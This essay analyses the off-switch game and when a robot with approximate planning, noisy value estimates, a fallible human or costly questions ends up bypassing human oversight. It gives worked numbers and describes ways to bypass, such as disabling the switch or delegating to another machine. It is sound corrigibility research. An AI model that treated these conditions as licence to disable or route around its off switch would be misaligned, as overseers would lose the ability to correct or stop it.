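# Off-switch deference when planning is approximate

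## The off-switch theorem and its assumption of exact planning

The off-switch game is a mathematical model of a machine that can decide whether a human gets the chance to turn it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *The Off-Switch Game* to study an old worry about artificial agents, which is that almost any objective gives them a reason to stay on. A robot sent for coffee, for example, cannot fetch it once someone has switched it off. Their remedy is to leave the robot unsure of its objective. If its goal is to do what is good for the human, and it doesn't know exactly what that is, then a human who reaches for the switch gives it useful evidence.

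Their main theorem is that if the human is rational, letting her decide is never worse, by the robot's own estimate, than acting without her. The proof assumes that the robot computes this estimate exactly. Machines that plan in large problems do not. They rely on trained networks, searches that stop early and behavior learned from reward, and very little published work directly examines how much of the theorem still holds in that case.

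### The rules

The game has one round and concerns one proposed action. U is the value of that action to the human, and it may be positive or negative. The human knows U. The robot has only a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the values that U might take. It moves first and has three options:

- It can bypass the human, acting at once in a way that leaves her no chance to stop it. Disabling the off switch is one way to do this. The payoff is U.
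- It can wait, which means that it announces the action and leaves her free to stop it. The payoff is U if she allows the action and 0 if she switches the robot off.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.

Robot and human share the payoff. A rational human allows the action exactly when U is at least 0.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) spells out some of the assumptions implicit in this short description: the robot can ask the human without any loss, both players know the rules, and the human has all the information that the robot has.

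### The theorem and its proof

The expected value of a quantity, written E[·], is its average over the belief, with each possible value weighted by its probability. Bypassing is worth E[U] to the robot, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the human lets every positive U through and replaces every negative U by 0, so the payoff is whichever of U and 0 is larger. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)]. The margin, written Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the best alternative:

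Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The theorem states that Δ is never negative. The proof takes two lines:

max(U, 0) ≥ U whatever U is, so E[max(U, 0)] ≥ E[U].

max(U, 0) ≥ 0 whatever U is, so E[max(U, 0)] ≥ 0.

The first inequality is strict if the belief gives some probability to U < 0, and the second is strict if it gives some to U > 0. A robot that considers both signs possible therefore has a strictly positive margin, and waiting is its only best move. This holds whatever the shape of the belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it holds even for a robot that is highly confident in its action.

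Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the human blocks the bad case. The margin is 4, which equals the expected harm that the human prevents, 0.2 × 20. The two are equal whenever acting looks good on average.

The margin by which asking beats acting shrinks as the robot grows more confident that the action is good. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the game, in which a software assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for its user. If the assistant's belief about the value of the booking is uniform between −40 and 60, booking outright is worth 10 and asking first is worth 18. If the belief is instead uniform between −10 and 90, booking outright is worth 40 and asking first is worth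 40.5. The theorem holds in both cases, but in the second, an assistant that undervalued asking by just 2 percent would book without asking.

### Waiting as free information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning "exactly analogous to the theorem of non-negative expected value of information". According to that theorem, an agent that can look at free evidence before choosing expects to do at least as well as if it chose straight away. The usual reference is I. J. Good's 1967 proof, though Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

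The version of the proof in Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* shows why the analogy is natural. To value a decision made now, the agent averages each act's value over the possible findings and picks the act with the best average. To value a decision made after learning the finding, it picks the best act for each finding and then averages the values of those acts. Picking first can't give a lower result, because the agent could always pick the same act for every finding. In the off-switch game, the finding is the human's answer, which tells the robot the sign of U. E[max(U, 0)] is the value of picking first and then averaging, and max(E[U], 0) is the value of averaging first and then picking.

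Good's guarantee doesn't fit the off-switch game perfectly, because it covers an agent that is free to ignore what it learns. Neth observes that waiting supplies information but also removes an option, since the robot can't hear a refusal and go ahead anyway. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows how much the freedom to ignore information can matter in a different setting, where an agent judges each choice by its worst expected value over a set of probability distributions. Free information can leave that agent worse off if it has to act on the signal. In the off-switch game, the robot loses nothing by giving up the option to overrule a rational human, because it would never gain by using it, but it may lose something if she can make mistakes.

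The proof also assumes, as Skyrms notes, that the decision maker is certain to update correctly on the evidence and to choose the best act afterwards. Neth objects that exact updating is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast general method for it, and that any chance of updating wrongly creates some situation in which the agent should turn down free evidence. I think this objection about updating has less force against the original game, because there the human's answer takes effect by itself and the robot has nothing left to work out. The calculation that matters comes earlier, when the robot compares waiting with bypassing.

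That calculation has to be consistent as well as roughly right. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) extends the free-information theorem to an agent that acts many times in a row. The proof uses optimal action values, meaning the total reward expected from an action if every later choice is perfect. It requires the value of an action today to equal the average of its values after the next observation. Exact values have this property by construction, but a trained network's estimates may not. The two-line proof above has the same weakness, because it compares two averages over the same belief. If a robot estimates the values of waiting and bypassing separately, no theorem guarantees that its estimate for waiting will be higher.

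### What the robot must get right

To wait for the reason that the theorem gives, the robot needs four things:

1. a belief about U;
2. a prediction that the human's choice will depend on U;
3. the two expectations, E[U] and E[max(U, 0)];
4. a correct comparison of the value of waiting with the alternatives.

The robot gets its belief from data and prior assumptions, and the belief is an input to planning. Computing the expectations and comparing them are part of planning. The prediction of the human's response is partly an input and partly planning. The rule that the human allows the action exactly when U is at least 0 is part of the robot's model of the world, but applying the rule to each possible U to calculate the value of waiting is part of planning. An exact planner computes every expected value correctly from its belief and picks the option with the largest.

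Wrong beliefs and wrong calculations cause different problems. Suppose the evidence supports the example's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, but the robot is overconfident and believes 0.99 and 0.01. It then values acting now at 9.7 and waiting at 9.9, so it still waits, as the theorem requires, despite being badly wrong about U. A mistaken belief about the human is more dangerous. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes a reply in which Carey argues that an agent with the wrong prior over the human's rationality or values can still resist correction within the framework meant to prevent it.

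Suppose instead that the robot has the right belief about U and correctly values acting at 4, but estimates the value of waiting at 3 when it is actually 8. It bypasses the human and gives up 4 units of expected value. This is a reversal, in which a planning error makes the robot bypass the human when an exact planner with the same belief would wait. Better evidence about U need not fix the error, because the robot's belief was already right.

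An assistant that plans exactly can also bypass the human, because she may lack information that it has. Garber and colleagues describe an assistant that knows which version of an operating system a piece of code suits, while only the human knows which version she runs. If the assistant always asks, the pair's expected payoff is 1. Under the best joint strategy, it runs code for the older version without asking and asks about code for the newer one, for an expected payoff of 7/4. Garber and colleagues list earlier papers that loosen the assumptions of shared payoffs, free feedback and a particular model of human error. Their own analysis drops the assumption that the human is fully informed but still assumes optimal play.

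### Why exact planning is out of reach

The calculations in the game itself are trivial. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) reduces the robot's problem to five numbers for any belief and any pattern of human error. If the human is rational, three are enough: the probability that U is at least 0, the average of U when it is at least 0, and the average of U when it is negative. In the example these are 0.8, 10 and −20.

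Those numbers are hard to compute exactly in a realistic task, because U sums up everything that would follow from an action, under every goal the human might have. Researchers study such tasks as assistance games, in which a human and a machine share one goal that only the human knows. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work on these games used around ten or fewer possible goals in small grid worlds, while the paper's own environment has about 10^400. A robot can go through ten goals one at a time, but no computer could list 10^400, so the robot has to sample or guess unless the problem's structure allows an exact shortcut.

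The number of possible futures grows quickly with planning depth, even when the goal is fully known, as in chess. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so looking ten moves ahead, counting both sides, means considering about 6 × 10^14 lines of play. A robot that is unsure of its goal faces this kind of growth in addition to the growth in possible goals.

### Three approximate planners

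An amortized policy is a trained network that outputs an action directly, without a new calculation for each decision. The name refers to spreading the heavy computation of training over many later answers, each of which takes very little. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, reports that a trained model took 0.4 milliseconds on a batch of 1,024 problems that took 8 seconds to solve from scratch. In its pure form, such a model does not use the objective again after training. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used a related method to train networks on about 15 billion move values from the chess engine Stockfish 16. Their largest network plays at grandmaster level in fast games against humans without any search, but it solves 95.4 percent of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 99.8 percent for Stockfish. In the off-switch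 game, an amortized policy would output "wait" or "bypass" without calculating the expected value of either. The theorem then describes the answer that training should have aimed for, but whether the network gives that answer has to be tested.

Truncated search calculates afresh for each decision, but it looks ahead only a limited number of steps or samples and estimates the rest. *Dream and Search to Control* (2020) uses Sutton and Barto's textbook distinction between background planning, which improves a policy or a set of value estimates in general, and decision-time planning, which searches from the agent's current state. Searching well takes a lot of computation. *Combining Q-Learning and Search with Amortized Value Estimates* (2019) reports that Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible continuations, uses hundreds or thousands of model evaluations per action during training,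 and upwards of a million simulations per step in some systems at test time. A robot with less computation available has to cut its search short, and in the off-switch game the whole advantage of waiting comes after the robot's own move, in the human's reply.

A reinforcement learning agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy or value estimates toward whatever earned more. It need not hold a belief about U. *The Oversight Game* (2025) recovers the off-switch game as a special case of a learned game in which an AI either acts on its own or asks for oversight. The incentive to ask comes from the learned reward structure, and the AI has no built-in uncertainty about what the human wants. A policy trained this way may wait every time for a reason other than the theorem's, so a change in the rewards could change its behavior even if the human's wishes stayed the same.

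These methods overlap a good deal in practice. Amos remarks that reinforcement learning researchers almost exclusively use a learned policy for control, so the result of training is usually an amortized policy. The chess values that Ruoss and colleagues used came from a search that stopped after 50 milliseconds per move, so their network approximates values that were already approximate. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (2020) suggests another mixture, in which an agent starts from the amortized answer and refines it with further computation when that answer is known to be poor. A single robot can therefore have errors from all three sources.

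## How small a planning error reverses the choice

An exact planner waits whenever waiting has a higher value than bypassing, however small the margin. A robot that only estimates these values needs a margin that is large compared with its errors, because a big enough error can make bypassing look better. The size of the margin depends on the robot's belief.

### The margin under a normal belief

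Suppose the robot's belief is a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and a positive mean μ, so that acting looks better than switching off. The confidence ratio, z = μ/σ, then determines how sure the robot is that the action is good. It is 84 percent sure at z = 1 and 97.7 percent sure at z = 2.

As in the earlier example, the margin is the expected harm that the human prevents, E[max(−U, 0)]. To compute it, write U as μ + σX, where X is a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The action is harmful when X falls below −z, and the harm is then σ(−z − X). Averaging this harm over the belief, with 0 for every case where the action is good, gives

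Δ = σ[φ(z) − zΦ(−z)]

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, e^(−z²/2)/√(2π), and Φ(−z) is the probability that X falls below −z.

Decision analysts have used this formula for decades, usually to calculate the expected value of perfect information, which is what a decision maker would gain on average by resolving all uncertainty before choosing. Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023), in *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions*, trace the formula to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in the 1960s. The margins below agree with the table of the same function in *Standard Distributions*, an appendix to a text on logistics.

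| z | Probability that the action is good | Average harm if it is bad | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.798σ | 0.399σ |
| 1 | 84.1% | 0.525σ | 0.083σ |
| 1.5 | 93.3% | 0.439σ | 0.029σ |
| 2 | 97.7% | 0.373σ | 0.0085σ |
| 3 | 99.87% | 0.283σ | 0.0004σ |

The margin is the probability of a bad action multiplied by the average harm a bad action does. Between z = 0 and z = 3, the probability falls by a factor of 370 and the average harm by a factor of less than 3. The tail of a bell curve shrinks roughly like e^(−z²/2), so each further step in confidence cuts the margin by a larger factor: about 5 from z = 0 to z = 1, 10 from 1 to 2, and 22 from 2 to 3.

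Lee and colleagues warn that the formula can mislead if the belief isn't normal, and in the off-switch game it can either overstate or understate the margin. A uniform belief with z = 3 contains no negative values, so its margin is zero. A belief with a 99 percent chance of a gain of 3.10σ and a 1 percent chance of a loss of 6.95σ has the same mean of 3σ and standard deviation of σ, but its margin is 0.07σ, about 180 times the normal figure. A robot that assigns a small probability to a large loss can therefore be very confident that acting is beneficial and still have a substantial reason to wait.

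### The 2ε rule

Let W be the exact value of waiting and A the exact value of acting at once, so that Δ = W − A. If each of the robot's estimates is off by at most ε, it values waiting at no less than W − ε and acting at once at no more than A + ε. These errors can reverse a choice to wait only if A + ε is greater than W − ε, which means that Δ is less than 2ε.

With ε = 0.01σ, reversals become possible once the margin falls below 0.02σ. This happens near z = 1.66, where the robot is about 95 percent sure that the action is good. Acting is then worth 1.66σ, so an error in each estimate of only 0.6 percent of that amount can reverse the choice.

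Each tenfold reduction in the planning error ε raises this point by less than one unit of z. Cutting ε to 0.001σ moves it to z = 2.50, where the robot is 99.4 percent sure, and cutting ε to 0.0001σ moves it to z = 3.18.

A margin below 2ε makes a reversal possible, but the errors still have to fall the wrong way. To see how often they do, suppose that each estimate carries its own independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.01σ. The difference between two such estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.0141σ, so the probability of a reversal is Φ(−Δ/0.0141σ). That is about 2 percent at z = 1.5, 27 percent at z = 2 and 49 percent at z = 3. By z = 3 the robot is practically tossing a coin between waiting and bypassing. (Reversals already occur at z = 1.5, where the margin is above 0.02σ, because normal noise has no maximum size and sometimes exceeds 0.01σ.)

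The robot could repeat its calculation and average the results. If the errors are independent, n repetitions divide the noise by √n. The robot then needs 15 repetitions at z = 2 and about 7,400 at z = 3 to reduce the probability of a reversal to 1 percent.

All of this concerns actions that look good on average. If μ is negative, the robot's best alternative to waiting is to switch itself off, and waiting is better by the same margin as for a positive mean of equal magnitude. An error of that size makes the robot switch itself off. The human may lose something useful, but the robot has not acted against her wishes. Errors would have to close a gap of 1.08σ to make the robot bypass her at z = −1, compared with 0.083σ at z = 1.

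### Action gaps and the loss from greedy choices

The same rule appears in reinforcement learning theory. In *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, Farahmand (2011) studies an agent that chooses between two actions by picking the one with the higher estimated value. The action gap is the difference between the two actions' exact values. Farahmand proves that if each estimate is within ε of the exact value, the agent can choose wrongly only where the gap is at most 2ε.

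That work was meant to explain why agents often perform almost perfectly while their value estimates are still poor. In one example, an agent moves along a chain of 500 states and improves its estimates in repeated rounds. After k rounds, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 0.95^k, but the loss in performance shrinks much faster, roughly in proportion to 0.95^(1.85k). Once an estimate is accurate enough to put the two actions in the right order, improving it further doesn't change the choice in that state.

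The benefit to an agent depends on how often it faces near-ties. Farahmand assumes that the probability that the gap lies between 0 and t is at most a constant times t^ζ, where a larger ζ means fewer near-ties. The loss is then at most a constant times ε^(1+ζ).

An off-switch robot may face many near-ties. Suppose it meets actions with the same σ and with z spread evenly between 0 and 4. The margin is below 0.02σ for 58 percent of them, below 0.002σ for 37 percent and below 0.0002σ for 20 percent. Over this range ζ is about 0.2. Making planning ten times more accurate would therefore cut the bound on the loss about 15-fold, but it would cut the number of decisions that an error could reverse by less than half.

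Losses also add up over time. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, show that a greedy agent with action values accurate to ε loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) over an endless series of decisions. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. When γ = 0, only the present choice counts and the bound is 2ε, as in the off-switch game. When γ = 0.99, the bound is 200ε. *Upper bounds on policy loss*, a set of notes adapted from their paper, splits the loss into at most 2ε from the present choice and the discounted loss from later choices.

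Singh and Yee add that an agent can lose little discounted reward without coming close to succeeding at its task. If an agent's only purpose is to reach a goal and γ is small, a policy that never reaches it can score almost as well as one that does. Similarly, a robot that bypasses the human every time at z = 3 loses an expected 0.0004σ per decision, so its total reward would be almost the same as that of a robot that always waits.

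### Whether a reversal costs much

Reversals happen only where the margin is below 2ε, so the regret from any one reversal is also below 2ε. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) makes the general point that a small action gap makes confusion more likely but also makes the resulting regret small. The noise example fits this description. Multiplying the probability of a reversal by the margin gives an expected regret of 0.0006σ at z = 1.5, 0.0023σ at z = 2 and 0.0002σ at z = 3.

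However, these figures are averages over the robot's own belief, which may be overconfident. Suppose the evidence supports a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 3, so z should be 1, but the robot believes the standard deviation is 1 and uses z = 3. It then puts the chance of harm at 0.13 percent when it should be 16 percent, and calculates a margin of 0.0004. Under the belief the evidence supports, the margin is 0.25, about 650 times larger.

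An exact planner with the same overconfident belief would still wait, so the human would stop the harmful actions. A robot with noise of 0.01 in each estimate bypasses her 49 percent of the time. It expects to lose an average of 0.0002 per decision by doing this, but the actual loss is about 0.12.

In the original paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent too confident in its evaluations will be hard to correct. *The Veto Variable* likewise names an overconfident agent and an irrational human as the two things that weaken deference. Overconfidence becomes dangerous when the robot's planning or the human's judgment is imperfect.

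Training can make the problem worse. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* trains a policy to pick the better action and weights each mistake by the action gap. For beliefs with the same σ, wrongly bypassing at z = 3 would count about 1/220 as much as wrongly bypassing at z = 1, so training would do very little to correct mistakes in the confident cases. If the gaps came from an overconfident belief, the weights would be wrong too.

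*Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) suggests a possible remedy. It changes how an agent updates its value estimates so that the best action stays the same but its lead over the others grows, and it reports significantly better performance in experiments. Waiting is always a best action when the human is rational, so a larger lead would make reversals rarer.

A designer could also make the robot less certain about what the human wants. For a mean of 2, raising σ from 1 to 2 increases the margin about 20-fold, from 0.0085 to 0.167. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examine how added uncertainty affects the robot's usefulness in a version of the game where the robot first receives a noisy signal of what the human wants. The robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what the signal justifies. More uncertainty than that strengthens the incentive to wait but makes the robot less useful,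 and its usefulness falls faster when it has more actions to choose from.

### Margins when the human makes mistakes

Up to here the human has never chosen wrongly. A second theorem in the original paper covers a human who might. Let π(U) be the probability that she allows an action worth U. A correction occurs when she overrides the robot's best guess, for example by stopping an action that looks good on average. For a normal belief,

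Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

where π′(U) is the rate at which her probability of allowing the action rises with its value. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and her decisions follow U closely. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections came at random, like lightning strikes. For a rational human, π jumps from 0 to 1 at U = 0. E[π′(U)] is then the height of the belief's curve at zero, φ(z)/σ, and the theorem reduces to the earlier formula for Δ.

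If the human is imperfect, the margin can be negative, and an exact planner then chooses not to wait. It acts without consulting her if μ is positive and switches itself off if μ is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where offering the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

It takes surprisingly few mistakes to remove the margin. Wängberg and colleagues analyze a human who picks the better option with a fixed probability, whatever the stakes. Suppose she errs with probability q, and let L be the margin for a rational human in units of σ. She now stops a share q of the good actions and lets through a share q of the bad ones, which changes the margin to

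Δ = σ[L − q(z + 2L)]

This is zero when q = L/(z + 2L), which is about 7 percent at z = 1 and 0.4 percent at z = 2. The tolerance is so low at z = 2 because good actions outnumber bad ones by 43 to 1, so nearly all of her mistakes stop a good action.

Human error and planning error also combine to lower the threshold for bypassing the human. If she errs 1 percent of the time, an exact planner bypasses her once z passes about 1.72. A planner with ε = 0.01σ could bypass her from about z = 1.42, where it assigns a 92 percent probability to the action being good.

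Most people are more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a human who allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means noisier decisions. Her decisions are close to random when U is near zero and reliable when it is far from zero. For a normal belief with a positive mean, the margin disappears at exactly β = σ²/(2μ). At that noise level, her overall error rate equals the chance that the robot would do harm by acting alone, Φ(−z), which is 16 percent at z = 1 and 2.3 percent at z = 2. Waiting is better than acting alone only if this human makes fewer mistakes than the robot would make without her.

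### Costly questions, repeated play and private information

Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with relaxing two further assumptions, that the game has a single round and that asking for feedback doesn't reduce the payoff, and with showing that the main results depend on the second. The table above gives a sense of how small any reduction must be, since it is subtracted from the margin. At z = 2, an exact planner bypasses the human if asking reduces the payoff by more than 0.0085σ, which is 0.4 percent of the action's expected value.

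In repeated play, switching the robot off may also end its later work, which has value F. If the human ignores F and stops every action with a negative U, each stop prevents some harm but loses F. The margin disappears once F reaches the average harm of a bad action, which is 0.53σ at z = 1 and 0.37σ at z = 2. If she takes F into account, she presses the switch only when the harm would be greater than F. The margin then stays positive but shrinks as if μ had grown by F. With F = σ, the margin at z = 1 falls to what it would otherwise be at z = 2.

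| What removes an exact planner's margin | z = 1 | z = 2 | z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human errors at a fixed rate | 7.1% | 0.42% | 0.013% |
| Human errors that are rarer at high stakes (overall rate) | 16% | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| Cost of asking | 0.083σ | 0.0085σ | 0.0004σ |
| Later work that the human ignores | 0.53σ | 0.37σ | 0.28σ |

Other sources of information can also weaken the incentive to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another way to learn about U might disable its switch, gather the information and then decide whether to act. If the other source is free and reveals U completely, this plan is worth as much as waiting for a rational human, so the margin is zero.

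Private information can also make bypassing the human optimal, as it does for the assistant that runs some code without asking. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always wait and still play optimally if its observations add nothing to what the human already knows.

Giving the human more information can lead the assistant to ask less often. In a variant of that case, her computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 of an operating system with equal probability, and the assistant has one of two equally likely types of code. If she sees only the first digit of the version, the best joint strategy is for the assistant to ask every time, which has an expected payoff of 1. If she sees the full version number, the best joint strategy is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking and ask only about the other. This has an expected payoff of 4/3, compared with 7/6 for asking every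 time.

The improvement comes from the assistant asking about only one type. Whenever it asks, the human knows which type she is judging and can block the single most damaging combination. Garber and colleagues show that letting the assistant send her a limited message beforehand can also reduce how often it waits.

They also caution that algorithms may behave differently when they miss the optimum. In the variant just described, always asking falls 1/6 short of the best strategy, so a planning error can also make an assistant ask when acting would be better.

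## Errors in the belief and errors in the action values

The 2ε rule allows for the worst combination of mistakes, in which the robot overestimates the value of bypassing and underestimates the value of waiting. A planner that calculates both values from the same belief can't make that combination, because a mistake in the belief changes both values and never makes the robot value bypassing above waiting.

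### One belief for every option

Let q be any belief about U, whether or not the evidence supports it, and write E_q[·] for an average under q. The two-line proof of the off-switch theorem doesn't depend on where the belief came from, so it applies to q too:

E_q[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E_q[U], 0)

A robot that works from q may be badly wrong about the values of waiting and bypassing, but it never ranks bypassing strictly higher as long as waiting carries no penalty and the robot models the human as rational.

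The same holds for a robot that plans with samples. Suppose it draws 100 possible values of U and takes their average as the value of bypassing. To value waiting, it replaces the negative values with 0 and averages again. The second average can't be lower than the first, no matter how many samples the robot draws or how poor the simulator that produced them. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which states that for a function whose graph never bends downward, such as max(U, 0), the average of the function is at least the function of the average. Skyrms derives the free-information theorem from the same inequality.

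Sharing samples also saves a great deal of computation. The noise of 0.01σ in the earlier example is roughly what a robot would get by averaging 10,000 samples for each option. With a separate set for each option, it bypasses the human 49 percent of the time at z = 3. With one set for both, a single harmful sample is enough to put waiting ahead, and the chance that 10,000 samples contain none is about 1 in 700,000. To put waiting ahead 99 percent of the time, the robot needs about 74 million samples per option if the sets are separate, but only about 3,400 in total if it shares them. (People who run simulations know this trick as common random numbers.)

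The result extends to a robot with many possible actions. For each action, announcing it and waiting scores at least as well as taking it without permission, so acting without permission is never strictly the best option.

However, the robot's simulated human has to respond to U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a robot that treats the human as part of its environment and assumes she allows actions with some fixed probability, regardless of their value. Such a robot never calculates a benefit from waiting. In the earlier example, where U is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, the human allows the action 80 percent of the time. A robot that knows this figure but doesn't model how her decision depends on U values waiting at 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and bypassing her at 4. It therefore bypasses her, even though its belief about U is correct and it uses that belief for both options.

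### Ties and rare catastrophes

A shared belief rules out a strict preference for bypassing but allows a tie. The crudest belief is a single predicted value of U. If the prediction is positive, waiting and bypassing are worth the same to the robot, and any doubt about the human's judgment makes it prefer bypassing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for a robot this certain, waiting is optimal only if the human is rational. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, reach a similar result for robots that learn what a human wants from her choices. If her rationality is limited, the robot will stay under her supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about her preferences, which a standard neural network that outputs one predicted value doesn't do.

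Sampling can produce the same false certainty. Suppose an action is worth 1 to the human except for a 1-in-10,000 chance that it is worth −1,000. Bypassing is then worth 0.9999 − 0.1 = 0.8999 and waiting is worth 0.9999, so the margin is 0.1. A robot that draws 1,000 samples has about a 90 percent chance (0.9999^1,000) of missing the bad case. If it does, every sample is 1, and the robot values both options at 1.

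If waiting reduces the payoff by 0.01, for example because the human takes time to answer, the robot now values waiting at 0.99 and bypasses her. An exact planner would accept the 0.01 loss to avoid an expected harm of 0.1. Over 10,000 such decisions, the robot bypasses the human about 9,050 times. It avoids a total loss of about 90 from waiting but causes an expected 905 in harm that she would have prevented.

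The robot's belief includes the catastrophe, but the sample it plans with does not. All 1,000 sampled values are identical, so the sample gives the robot no warning, even though it doesn't rule out a disaster. If the chance of disaster were 0.3 percent, 1,000 samples would still all miss it about 5 percent of the time, and the expected harm would be 3, which is 300 times the loss from waiting.

The robot needs about 46,000 samples to have a 99 percent chance of seeing the bad case at least once. It needs far fewer if it deliberately draws the bad case more often and gives each draw less weight. If a tenth of its samples come from the bad case, 1,000 samples will include about 100 of them, each with a thousandth of its usual weight. The shared-belief result still holds because it applies to any non-negative weights. But the robot can only do this for bad cases it has foreseen.

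### Estimating each option separately

Many planners don't calculate the values of their options from a common belief. A network may have separate outputs for waiting and bypassing, or a search may explore the two moves along separate branches with separate random samples. In these cases, Jensen's inequality doesn't guarantee that the estimates put the options in the right order. The order can be wrong even when each estimate is accurate on average, as the 49 percent figure shows.

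A designer could restore the order through the network's architecture. The network would estimate the value of acting and a margin that is forced to be at least 0, rather than estimating the two values separately. It would then calculate the value of waiting by adding the margin to the larger of 0 and the value of acting. However poorly it was trained, this network couldn't rank bypassing strictly above free waiting. But it also couldn't recognize cases where the human's judgment is so bad that the true margin is negative, so a car that used it would let the toddler decide whether to switch it off.

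### Many ways to bypass

When the robot estimates the value of each action separately, the number of options also matters. A robot could avoid being stopped by disabling the switch, acting before the human can reach it, or handing the job to another machine. If each estimate contains some error, the option that looks best is probably ahead partly by luck.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that a decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. Their "true value" is what the decision maker would find with unlimited time, money and computing power, so the errors they study include planning errors. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the option that is really best,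 and its true value is at most the best option's true value. The chosen option's error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error. The best option's error averages zero because its estimate is unbiased, so the chosen option's error averages zero or more.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, all the options have the same true value and the estimates have independent normal errors. The highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten.

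The effect is smaller when one option is clearly best, but the reduction is less than the paper first reported. For three options with true values one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the best one 73 percent of the time. The paper originally reported an average disappointment of 0.22 standard deviations in this case. Smith and Winkler raised the figure to 0.54 in a 2007 correction because of an error in their simulation.

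Suppose the robot in the off-switch game has one action that waits for the human and ten that bypass the human. The ten bypass actions have the same exact value, and the estimate of each of the eleven action values has independent noise of 0.01σ.

| z | Chance of reversal, one way to bypass | Chance of reversal, ten ways to bypass |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2% | 12% |
| 2 | 27% | 72% |
| 3 | 49% | 90% |

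A more resourceful robot would find more ways to bypass the human and, with the same noise in each estimate, would choose one of them more often. If the robot instead had ten ways to ask for permission and one way to act without permission, the curse would bias it toward waiting.

Errors that the estimates share reduce the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for developing an oil field. If every plan's valuation uses the same estimate of how much oil there is, an error in that estimate raises or lowers all the valuations together and doesn't favor any one plan. A robot that evaluates all its options from one set of samples gets the same benefit.

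Even then, the curse can inflate a robot's confidence in its chosen action. Suppose it considers ten actions, and the evidence for each supports a belief whose mean and standard deviation are both σ, so z should be 1. If the robot's estimates of the means have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5σ, the chosen action's estimated mean is 1.77σ on average. At that value, the margin in favor of waiting is 0.015σ, when it should be 0.083σ. If waiting lowers utility by 0.03σ, the robot bypasses the human, even though it uses the same belief to value waiting and acting.

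Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as noisy evidence and combining it with a prior expectation, which pulls high estimates down. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from. In the example with ten ways to bypass, a robot that knew they were equivalent could average the ten estimates instead of picking the highest, which would reduce the chance of a reversal at z = 2 from 72 percent to 21 percent.

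### Agents that might update badly

The robots considered so far handle probabilities in the standard Bayesian way, apart from calculation errors. Good's theorem assumes the agent is certain it will use new evidence well, and an agent that expects to misuse the evidence may prefer not to have it. Skyrms's examples are a prisoner who expects a parasite to make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes, and a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst act.

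In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth explains the theorem with a race between two horses that are equally likely to win. A bet on either horse wins $1 or loses $2, so a gambler does best not to bet. A weather forecast would tell him which horse has a 3/4 chance of winning. Betting on that horse has an expected value of 3/4 − 2/4 = $0.25, so the forecast is worth having.

But suppose the gambler might react to the forecast backward and bet on the wrong horse, which is worth −$1.25. If the chance of this is m, the forecast is worth 0.25 − 1.5m dollars, and he should refuse to hear it if m is above 1/6. If a losing bet costs $2.90, the forecast is worth only $0.025 to a gambler who never makes this mistake, and a 1.3 percent chance of making it is enough to make the forecast harmful. As the benefit of the information shrinks, a smaller chance of error is enough to outweigh it.

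The theorem depends on what the agent expects, not on how well it actually updates. Neth points out that Good's argument doesn't apply to an agent that always updates correctly but isn't certain that it will.

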